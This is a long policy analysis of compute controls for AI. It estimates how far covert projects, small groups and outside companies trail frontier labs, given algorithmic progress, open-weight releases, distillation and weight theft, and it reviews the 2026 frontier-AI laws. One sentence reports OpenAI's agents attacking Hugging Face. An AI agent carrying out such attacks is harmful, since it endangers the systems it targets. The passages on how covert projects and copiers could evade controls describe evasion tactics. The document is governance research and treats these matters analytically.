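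The estimate covers only pretraining, so it omits later improvements such as fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning. Rates that include those improvements should be higher. A rate for catching up could be higher still if it is based on the later model that matches an earlier one's test score with the least compute, because it then also counts whatever that model's developer copied from stronger models and any special preparation for the test. Such a rate might suit an outsider who can copy a leader, but it would be far too fast for one working alone.

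Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of past performance gains to larger training runs and the other 5 to 40 percent to better algorithms. An outsider whose compute barely grew would therefore have missed most of the improvement, even if it had adopted every new algorithm immediately.

### Gains that depend on scale

The formula uses the same *a* for every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that this is wrong, because some methods save a much larger proportion of compute in large runs than in small ones.

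They first trained a small transformer and changed its components one at a time to measure how much more compute each older component needed. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over a pre-transformer system, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for methods they had not tested, the total at small scale was below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

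They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. If the trend continues, an early transformer's advantage reaches 352-fold at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size of a typical notable training run in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another 3.7-fold at that size. The remaining improvements, whose benefit didn't vary with scale, contributed only 2.6-fold.

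These factors multiply to about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, which is about 1.35-fold a year and slower than Moore's law. In the formula, the difference is large:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Wait for a 100-fold gap | Extra wait if the outsider has a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |
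| 1.35-fold | 7.5 years | 3.7 years |

Small groups can still benefit substantially from better methods. One H100 can perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds, and a small group with 100 H100s could do 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in less than four days, which is in the range where Gundlach and colleagues find large gains. The group can use the transformer almost as well as a rich laboratory did in 2023. It would lose out on newer methods whose benefits appear only in runs far larger than it could carry out, and nobody knows how many future methods will be like that.

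The past rate also includes gains that an outsider cannot make again. A developer that uses transformers already has the savings from replacing LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of modern models can appear to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The method stayed the same, but its calculated advantage over LSTMs grew as compute increased. For an outsider today, *a* should measure progress from current methods, which could be much slower than the historical rate.

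These results warrant caution. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trends far beyond what Gundlach and colleagues tested. Better settings might also have made the large LSTMs more competitive. The study covers only methods introduced by 2023, though it cites a later estimate that training models to reason improves them as much as ten times the pretraining compute would. Those models cost much more to run.

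If the main result holds for newer methods, limits on chips could slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use. A method that looks mediocre in a small test might be excellent in a large run, and a researcher without enough compute for the large run would never find out. A worldwide limit on compute would then reduce *a* for everyone, including an outsider who depends on published research. If the limit applied only to the outsider, other people would keep making the discoveries.

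### Budgets that grow and chips that wear out

A successful outside company would probably spend more each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. A covert project, on the other hand, might be unable to buy any chips after it starts, and those it has will gradually fail. The results below assume threefold yearly progress in methods and the same 100-fold gap:

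| Outsider's compute | Wait | Extra wait if it starts with a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.1-fold a year | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| Grows 1.37-fold a year | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Stays constant | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Shrinks by a fifth a year | 5.3 years | 2.6 years |

A one-time cut therefore does little to a company whose investors keep giving it more money. A limit on growth does more, since the wait gets longer for each more demanding capability. For a covert project, preventing it from replacing failed chips is about as useful as finding some of its chips. If a fifth of the chips failed each year without being replaced and methods improved by less than 25 percent a year, the project would never close the gap. This is the only case in which the formula produces a permanent limit rather than a delay.

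If all the chips failed after five years, roughly as one reader of AI Futures Project's scenario expected, the outsider would have only those five years to close its compute gap. Methods that improved threefold a year could close a gap of at most 243-fold in that time. The limit would be 32-fold if they improved twofold a year, and about 4.5-fold if they improved 1.35-fold a year.

Another participant in that discussion worried that a long pause would be harmful if chip design continued to improve, and suggested also banning research on more efficient chips so that development would resume slowly if the agreement collapsed. The ban would be most useful if methods were also improving slowly. In the formula, holding *g* at 1 instead of 1.37 lengthens the wait from 4.6 to 6.6 years when methods improve twofold a year, but only from 3.3 to 4.2 years when they improve threefold.

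The outsider can still fall further behind the leader. If the leader's training compute keeps growing about fivefold a year and the outsider's grows by 37 percent, the outsider needs about 1.9 years to match each year of the leader's progress, even if both use the same methods. Each year of the leader's progress therefore adds almost a year to the outsider's lag. This is somewhat reassuring for people who want careful developers to stay ahead, but it doesn't help anyone who fears a particular capability that the leader already has.

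Some controls may also take longer to install than the delay they would cause an outsider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) counts more efficient algorithms among the main threats to compute controls. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall by a factor of 420 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. A hundred H100s could then do the work in ten weeks at the shorter end of that range and in less than a week at the longer end, if the gains applied to runs of that size. The meters would need to enforce a much lower threshold than governments planned when they ordered them.

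### Experiments, use and automated research

The formula treats all of the outsider's compute as available for one training run, but the outsider also needs chips for experiments and for running its finished models. If methods improve threefold a year, setting aside half its chips for these purposes adds about six months to the wait.

The effect on experiments could be more serious. An outsider that cannot use other people's methods has to find its own, and with fewer chips it tests fewer ideas. If a tenfold cut in chips also doubles the time it takes to make the same improvement in methods, *a* falls from 3 to about 1.7 and the wait becomes 8.0 years. The cut then adds 4.7 years to the wait, compared with 1.6 when methods came from elsewhere.

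How much high running costs hinder an outsider depends on what it wants the model for. A reasoning model that saves nine-tenths of the training compute shortens the wait by 1.6 years, but it costs more to run on each problem. A small group that needs help with one dangerous project may readily accept that cost, while a state-backed laboratory that wants a million copies to work as researchers needs enough chips to run them all.

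AI that does research could raise *a* during the wait. If it made an outsider's methods improve twice as fast, roughly the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, *a* would rise from 3 to 9 and the wait for a 100-fold gap would fall to 1.8 years. A tenfold cut in chips would add only 11 months to the wait. But the outsider would need good models and chips to run them, so a group with few chips would get less of this speed-up than Anthropic does.

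The timing of an agreement matters for the same reason. In the AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the planners writes that covert projects become much more worrying if the agreement starts after AI has automated most of the programming in AI research. The agreement in the scenario starts a year before that point. The planner thinks this would work very well, and that starting even earlier would be better. A project that already has an automated researcher when inspections begin has less research left to do and can do it faster.

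### Why Plan A's covert project takes more than a decade

In *AI 2040*, developers reach superintelligence in 2031 if there is no agreement. One reader calculated that with Plan A in force from 2030, the scenario's covert project gets there around 2044. The reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when Plan A requires developers to publish their methods.

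A member of the AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. Roughly half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents do AI research and development, which is about 200 times the covert project's 500,000. He added that the answer also depends on how many improvements in methods reach the covert project.

If the 200-fold gap is *N* ÷ *B* and the project gets no new chips, it closes the gap in 4.8 years when methods improve threefold a year and in 7.6 years when they improve twofold. For the delay to last ten years, methods can improve at most 1.7-fold a year, and for it to last 14 years, about 1.5-fold. This is only a rough test, because the lawful developers don't put all their research chips into one training run, but it shows how much the planners' answer depends on slow progress in methods.

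The planners seem to expect slow progress. One of them imagined a hidden project improving its methods 10- to 100-fold over a decade. That is 1.26- to 1.58-fold a year, well below the 2.7-fold a year that Ho and colleagues found for the whole field. At the planner's rates, a project with a constant number of chips would need 10 to 20 years to close a 100-fold gap.

Someone who works alone might well progress that slowly. Suppose that all improvements have to come from the project's own experiments, and ask how long the project would take to do what developers with 200 times its compute do in one year. The answer depends on how strongly the speed of research responds to compute:

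| Speed of research rises with | Time to do the larger developers' one year of work |
|---|---|
| Compute | 200 years |
| The square root of compute | 14 years |
| The cube root of compute | 6 years |
| The sixth root of compute | 2.4 years |

The square root gives almost exactly the scenario's 14 years. This means that 14 years isn't absurd for a project that has to do its own research. It doesn't confirm the scenario, because the scenario used a more detailed model and nobody has established that the square root is right. If the project had the supplement's median of 1.5 million chips instead of 500,000, the square root would give about eight years.

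The reader's objection remains strong because, under Plan A, the project could read what the lawful developers publish instead of doing all its own research. It could easily copy new architectures and training procedures from papers. Large collections of training tasks would be harder to copy, as would software tuned to particular hardware, and the project could not use a method that only works with millions of chips. According to one participant in the discussion, an author of the scenario conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulators, because making companies publish would not discourage research enough. If regulators failed and published methods kept improving at least twofold a year, the formula gives a delay of less than eight years.

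Another objection is that superintelligence might eventually require little compute. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* pointed out that, on the common estimate of a brain's computing power, 1.5 million H100-equivalents can perform at least as many operations a second as 1.5 million human brains. One of the planners replied that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects, which is Plan A's usual reason for adding chips. That doesn't show that a covert project would be slow, and the reader went on to ask what would stop it from rediscovering an algorithm that everyone else had agreed not to use.

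The supporter of the proposal to restrict chips heavily while letting methods improve thought it would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That estimate depends on a similar assumption. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a capability would take 15 years to reach only if it initially required 14 million times the compute anyone had, or more if anyone added chips. With a more modest 100-fold gap, the wait would last 15 years only if methods improved by no more than 36 percent a year. The estimate is therefore plausible only if scarce chips greatly slow the discovery of better methods, or if superintelligence requires vastly more compute than anyone has.

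A long wait also gives inspectors more chances to find the project. The reader who favoured dismantling the chip industry put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent. If the chance is 70 percent over 14 years and the risk of discovery is the same each year, a project that needs only five years has a 35 percent chance of being discovered. Underestimating a project's speed would therefore also mean overestimating the chance of detecting it.

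On balance, the planners are right that a secret group with a two-hundredth of the compute would progress slowly if it had to discover everything itself. But under their plan, regulators would require everyone to share their research, so the group could read most of what it would otherwise need to discover. The plan therefore works only if regulators can also slow that research. If they can't, five to eight years is a better guess for the delay than more than a decade.

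### How to measure the delay

We don't know how fast a developer with limited compute improves when it can read published research but cannot use the leading laboratories' models. Existing estimates of the rate of improvement come mostly from developers whose budgets were growing, and they don't separate what a developer found itself from what it learned from others.

Researchers could obtain part of this evidence at fairly low cost by training models with the methods of successive years at fixed budgets of, say, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. This would extend the work of Gundlach and colleagues past 2023 and to the sizes that matter for small groups and outside companies. A hundred H100s could do a run of 10²² FLOP in three days, though one of 10²⁴ would take them most of a year. If methods improved threefold a year at all three budgets, working at a smaller scale would not slow outsiders' progress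 in methods, and each tenfold cut in their chips would delay them by about 1.6 years. If methods improved only 1.35-fold a year, the delay would be more than twice as long.

Measuring how experiments depend on compute would cost more. A government could give equally skilled teams 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100s for two years, let them read everything in print, and record how much each team reduced the compute needed to pass the same tests. The chips would cost about $340 million at the 2025 price, less than the computing for one frontier training run. If the teams used only their own discoveries, the smallest team would be ten times slower than the largest under the square-root rule, but only about twice as slow under the sixth-root rule. Even a fairly noisy experiment could distinguish the two rules. The government could then withhold recent published methods from some teams to measure how much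 of a covert project's speed comes from its own chips and how much from everyone else's research.

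## How much outsiders depend on the leaders' models and research

A developer with too few chips can still skip work that the leaders have already done. It can download a model whose weights have been released, train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, read published methods, or steal unreleased weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

An outsider who downloads an open-weight model avoids the whole training run and the research behind it. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. A small group with 100 H100s would need about 4.6 years to do that much computing. An outside company with 29,000 H100s could do it in six days, so downloading the model would mostly save it experiments and engineers' time.

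The open-weight models available to outsiders are somewhat out of date. Between January and late May 2026, the best ones were on average four months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI calculated this lag by combining many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the results. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

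The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore near the low end of what these data support. Epoch AI also warns that the true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leaders don't always release their best models.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, quantifies the first of those warnings. Using 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons, it measures the time between the first closed model passing a score threshold and the first open model doing so. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers of open models have probably trained on the public questions or very similar material. Part of the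 difference may also come from faulty hosting, which can lower a model's score. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for hacking skills alone. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and warns against extending either figure to other skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on its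 own cyber index.

| Analysis | Tests | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | About 7 months |
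| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

The analysts disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk since 2025, when it was six to ten months, while the threshold analysis found that the general lag had grown since January 2025. Changes of a month or two are no larger than the effect of choosing a different test, so neither trend is well established.

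For a small group, how far a downloaded model lags behind the leaders' models may matter less than what it can do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

### Chip controls after a release

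Once anyone can download a capable model, chip controls no longer delay access to its capabilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the leaders' performance within a year. Inspectors would ignore such a card even under the strictest proposal described earlier, which allows anyone to keep 16 H100s. If the trend holds and somebody keeps releasing weights, a small group will wait about a year at most for a capability the leaders already have.

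A release is also final, and AISI points out that the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse and ban users.

Chips still limit how many copies an outsider can run. A long run with GLM-5.2 on one of the simulated networks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, cost AISI an estimated $46. At that price, a small group could pay for a thousand runs ($46,000) but not ten million ($460 million). Chips also limit how far an outsider can improve the model. In 100 days, 100 H100s can add only about 6 percent as much training as Moonshot put into Kimi K2.5.

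Chip controls can still delay the next open models. Chinese companies make many of the best ones, and they compete for scarce chips. If tighter controls set Moonshot and Z.ai back by six months, everyone who relies on their releases would get new models six months later, including small groups that the controls could never reach directly.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, spares a developer much of the trial and error the stronger model needed to learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this could make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on a science test, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics test. The large difference between the two tests suggests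 that narrow benchmarks exaggerate the benefit. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that, across a broad range of skills, distillation reduces the compute needed a few-fold, but probably not tenfold.

By the delay formula in the previous section, a three- to sixfold saving would shorten an outsider's wait by about nine to 15 months if methods improve threefold a year.

Smaller copies also perform worse. R1 answered 71.5 percent of the science questions correctly, a copy with 32 billion parameters answered 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion answered 33.8 percent. Guessing would get about 25 percent. A distilled model also still needs large-scale practice of its own to reason well in unfamiliar settings, so distillation doesn't remove the need for chips.

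A leader can make this copying harder by closing suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning, or selling its best model only to customers it knows. Governments can make large-scale copying illegal and let rival companies share what they know about it. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that copiers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. A cut at the low end of that range may not be enough. Epoch AI says that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, and that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. A 90 percent cut would leave 10 billion, more than enough for a copy of that kind, while a 99 percent cut would leave 1 billion, which is too little.

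One company's safeguards may also just send copiers to another company. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites unnamed sources who say that Anthropic's measures pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they found looser. If that is true, how much outsiders can copy depends on the leader with the weakest safeguards.

### What is known about Chinese distillation

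American companies and officials made several accusations in 2026, and the public evidence for all of them is thin.

| Date | Accusation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax harvested more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts | Anthropic's own investigation |
| July | Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser: Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 | His statement |
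| September | OpenAI: people linked to Moonshot were behind the core of a campaign involving more than 15,000 users | OpenAI's own investigation |
| Autumn | The Information, a news site: DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on outputs of GPT-6 Astra for their latest models | Anonymous sources |

*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported the July accusation. Researchers soon objected that nobody had produced evidence for it, and some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that OpenAI's accusation came on 30 September, amid rising tension between Washington and Beijing. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. IBTimes UK adds that no independent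 party has published server logs, account records or training data that would settle the latest claims, and that similar outputs don't prove copying.

Somebody in China quite likely collected outputs on a large scale, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report finding such campaigns. These companies aren't neutral, since they also want laws against distillation. They can't tell from their account records how much the outputs improved any particular Chinese model.

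Tests of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provide some indirect evidence of this dependence. On a test of exploiting browser flaws, the leading American models scored 76.2 percent on average, Kimi K3 32.2 and GLM-5.2 24.4. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason why Kimi K3 did so badly despite being strong on general benchmarks. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer who trained on Claude's answers would have had few examples of hacking to use.

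That explanation fits, but so does an ordinary lag. The leaders' hacking skills jumped in April 2026, and a July model four to seven months behind would have missed the jump however its developer had trained it. CAISI had found something similar with GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open model for cyber work when it came out but was still well below the strongest closed American models.

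Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that distillation campaigns are serious but don't fully explain Chinese progress (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He pointed to designs that Chinese laboratories invented to save compute, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Z.ai has adopted. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives distillation more weight. It argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from several months now, if it closed off both distillation and evasion of the chip controls. A few-fold saving from distillation would account for a good part of that difference, so the figure isn't absurd, but Anthropic doesn't say how much each measure would contribute.

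### Copied methods and stolen weights

An outsider that uses published methods can skip the failed experiments, but it still has to do the training run. Epoch AI says a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Just learning that something works can save followers years, because they know which idea to use their chips on.

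Companies can publish less, and governments can restrict what researchers disclose. But leaders and outsiders read each other's published work, and researchers who change jobs take methods with them, even unpublished ones.

Stealing a model's weights saves an outsider the most. The thief gets a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and may even get it before its owner releases it, which would eliminate the lag. The thief still needs chips to run the model and doesn't get the next version. A state-backed laboratory would benefit most because it has spies and data centres, while a small group would probably benefit only if the thief made the weights public. None of the 2026 accusations above concerns stolen weights, although headlines used the word "stealing".

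The remedy for model theft is security at the laboratories and their cloud providers, which becomes more important during a pause in training. A stolen model normally falls behind within months, but if the leaders stop training, it stays at the frontier until they start again. Governments that want the leaders to stop should therefore secure the existing weights first.

### If the leaders stopped publishing

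If the leading American companies stopped publishing research papers, little would change. They already keep the details of their best models secret, and followers have still stayed within months of them. To cut outsiders off, the leaders would also have to stop selling access to new models, since rivals can study a product and train on its outputs.

Developers who train their own base models would slow down but not stall. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying probably doesn't give them everything they need. But they might miss the rare large advances. Transformers and reasoning models both came from companies with a lot of compute, and Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with less compute will innovate faster than those with more. A state-backed laboratory that lost access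 to the leaders' models and research might therefore keep improving its models at a decent pace for years, then wait a long time for the next large advance.

Groups that only adapt other people's models depend far more on other developers, but not necessarily on American ones. Developers from Japan to Africa build on open models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Chan notes that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. If OpenAI and Anthropic shut down, these groups would still get whatever the Chinese companies released next. They would stall only if every capable developer stopped releasing weights.

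That could happen without any rule. Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, and Meta has become less enthusiastic about openness, though it says it will eventually offer open versions. Baidu moved toward openness after DeepSeek's success with R1. Companies open their weights when this brings in users and close them when they want to charge for their best model, so a small group's progress depends on business decisions it has no say in.

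### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, reports suggested that some American officials might ban companies in the United States from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, promoted it, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed later, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement Anthropic published that month, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated one, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries most that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression, which they could do whether or not they publish the weights. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks,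 a risk he thinks open weights may increase.

He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would address neither danger, since the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses. He is clearly right about outsiders, because a group that ignores scaling rules would also ignore a ban on downloading. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with his usual measures on chips and distillation.

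The letter's supporters think openness helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic cited in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, finds this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Amodei doubts that broad access favours defenders in every field. He fears that a biological attack might need only a little time and common materials, while defence would take years even if everything went well.

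The Hugging Face case shows that open models can help a skilled defender, but not who gains more overall. A result from October counts somewhat against the optimists. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who publish a fix may be telling attackers where to look, and they have to get fixes to users faster than they used to.

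Thezvi objects more bluntly that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent a catastrophe that such a model makes possible. The investor David Sacks said the signatories ask only that open-source AI "should be allowed". Thezvi took this to mean that open models should be exempt from rules that bind closed ones. To some extent they already are, because the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly leaves them out. Both sides also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

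Compulsory testing is the most useful proposal here because it happens before a model's release, which nobody can reverse. It would have to apply to the Chinese developers who make the strongest open models, so it needs the Chinese government's agreement. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit as well. Without such cooperation, American tests would delay American open models, and small groups would download the Chinese ones.

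### The dispute over publishing all research

Plan A requires research code and results to be published, but weights stay secure and governments ban further advanced open-weight models. Critics object that a hidden project could read what it needed, and the plan's text partly concedes this. In the AI Futures Project scenario, a Chinese company in 2031 finds early signs of a method for continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from little data. The scenario says that for any covert project, "it would be a huge gift".

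Supporters answer that openness allows governments to stop the method. In the scenario, researchers around the world notice the result, argue about it in public and alarm the American regulators, and the two presidents eventually agree on a ban. If the company had kept the result secret, it might have built the dangerous system before anyone objected. Openness would also make it much easier to catch lawful companies cheating, since competitors could read their code.

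This is a good argument about lawful developers, but it applies much less to the hidden project, which would read the same paper on the same day and has no reason to obey the ban. The ban would deprive it only of the follow-up work that lawful companies would have done. That work might provide most of the value of a method that needs millions of chips and years of refinement, but it would add very little to one that already works in a small test.

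One critic liked the openness but objected that the two governments would have no way to settle what to ban except by making threats. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that muddling through with full information would still be better than the present situation, and that Plan A would work fairly well even without the ban on open weights. But without that ban, a covert project could download a strong base model instead of using scarce chips to train one.

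Governments could show new methods to inspectors from both countries immediately but delay publication by a year or two. Small groups and outside companies would learn of each method late, but a covert project run by either government would learn of it immediately from the inspectors.

### Ways to measure the dependence

A follower might stay four months behind the leaders because it copies everything, or because it does the same research with slightly fewer chips. These two kinds of follower would behave very differently if the leaders stopped, so we can't judge how dependent a developer is from a lag of four or seven months alone.

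The best evidence would come from capabilities that leaders have demonstrated but not sold. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners in April 2026, and AISI counts it among the largest jumps in cyber skill it has seen. At the usual lag of four to seven months, an open model should have matched those results between August and November. AISI could run its 70 tasks on every new open release to find out when one does. If the lag is no longer than usual, developers can evidently reach that level without the leaders' outputs, while a lag of 18 months would suggest that they needed them. The comparison should include equally hard skills that the leaders sell freely, because a long lag could also mean that cyber skills are difficult to train.

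Anthropic's safeguards against copying give researchers a second chance to measure this dependence, but only if OpenAI and Google tighten theirs at about the same time. Researchers could then check whether the next models from developers accused of copying fall further behind the leaders than those from developers never accused of it.

A controlled experiment would measure this dependence more cleanly. A leading laboratory could license its outputs to independent researchers, who would train identical models at several sizes, half with those outputs and half without. They would then compare how much compute each group needed to reach the same scores on private tests. If the outputs reduced the compute needed sixfold, losing access to them could delay an outsider by more than a year, but if the reduction were 1.5-fold, the delay would be only three or four months.

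To test how much groups that adapt other people's models depend on new releases, researchers could give each of several teams a year-old open model, 100 H100s and six months, and measure how much of the gap to the current frontier they close. If the teams close a tenth of it, a halt to open releases would leave such groups nearly where they are, but if they close half, even the groups with the fewest chips could keep improving for some time with models they have already downloaded.

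## What governments can do to a developer who refuses

An outsider with its own chips and a good open-weight model needs little more from other developers, but it still operates in some country, whose government can fine it, close its data centre or arrest its director. So far, the governments that have passed laws on the most powerful models have mostly asked developers for documents.

### Whom the laws of December 2026 cover

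Two of the four main laws are in force, and the other two take effect within weeks.

| Law | Training compute above | Revenue test for the main duties | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force for these models |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million a year | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
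| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million a year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | From 1 January 2027 |

The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold has high-impact capabilities, so the rules for models with systemic risk apply to it. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, the strongest power in any of the four laws.

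California was the first US state to pass such a law, which DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) describes as largely a transparency law. New York and Illinois followed its pattern. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer above the revenue limit must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Illinois has the same deadline, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

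In New York and Illinois, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. These laws therefore don't require a laboratory to report a quiet theft that injures nobody, the kind that would help a covert project most.

In its engrossed form, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a requirement for an independent audit every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act but can't stop a training run.

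None of the four laws limits how much compute a developer may use. The New York and Illinois laws come closest, because they bar a large developer from developing a frontier model until it files a statement. But the statement only lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A developer that didn't file would owe $100,000 for a 100-day run. A separate $1 million fine for the missing document would bring the total to $1.1 million, about 0.2 percent of the $500 million that the computing for a frontier run costs.

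These laws also hold a developer to its own promises. If its published plan says it will stop training at some sign of danger, it breaks the law by carrying on. But each developer writes its own plan, and one that cares nothing for safety would promise very little. A developer can also change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The four kinds of outsider escape these laws in different ways. The small group is far below the thresholds, even the lower European one. It probably stays outside New York's law even if it fine-tunes a very large downloaded model. New York adds the original training to a model's total, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use.

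The outside company can avoid many of these duties by having no revenue. If it trains above 10²⁶ FLOP, it is a frontier developer as soon as training starts, but if investors fund it and it sells nothing, it needs no safety plan, audit or filing. It still has to report incidents, though New York and Illinois fine only large developers for failing to do so. New York originally defined a large developer by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment substituted the revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million. European law has no revenue test, but its definition excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. A rich, secretive company with no product is therefore largely free of these duties, although people worried about outsiders have more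 reason to watch it than any other private developer.

A state-backed laboratory that belongs to a government is exempt in New York and Illinois, where a "person" must be nongovernmental. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a nominally private laboratory is subject to the law if people in those states can use its models. Collecting a fine could be difficult, however, if the laboratory has no American assets. The covert project would have to report itself, and none of the four laws assigns anyone to look for it.

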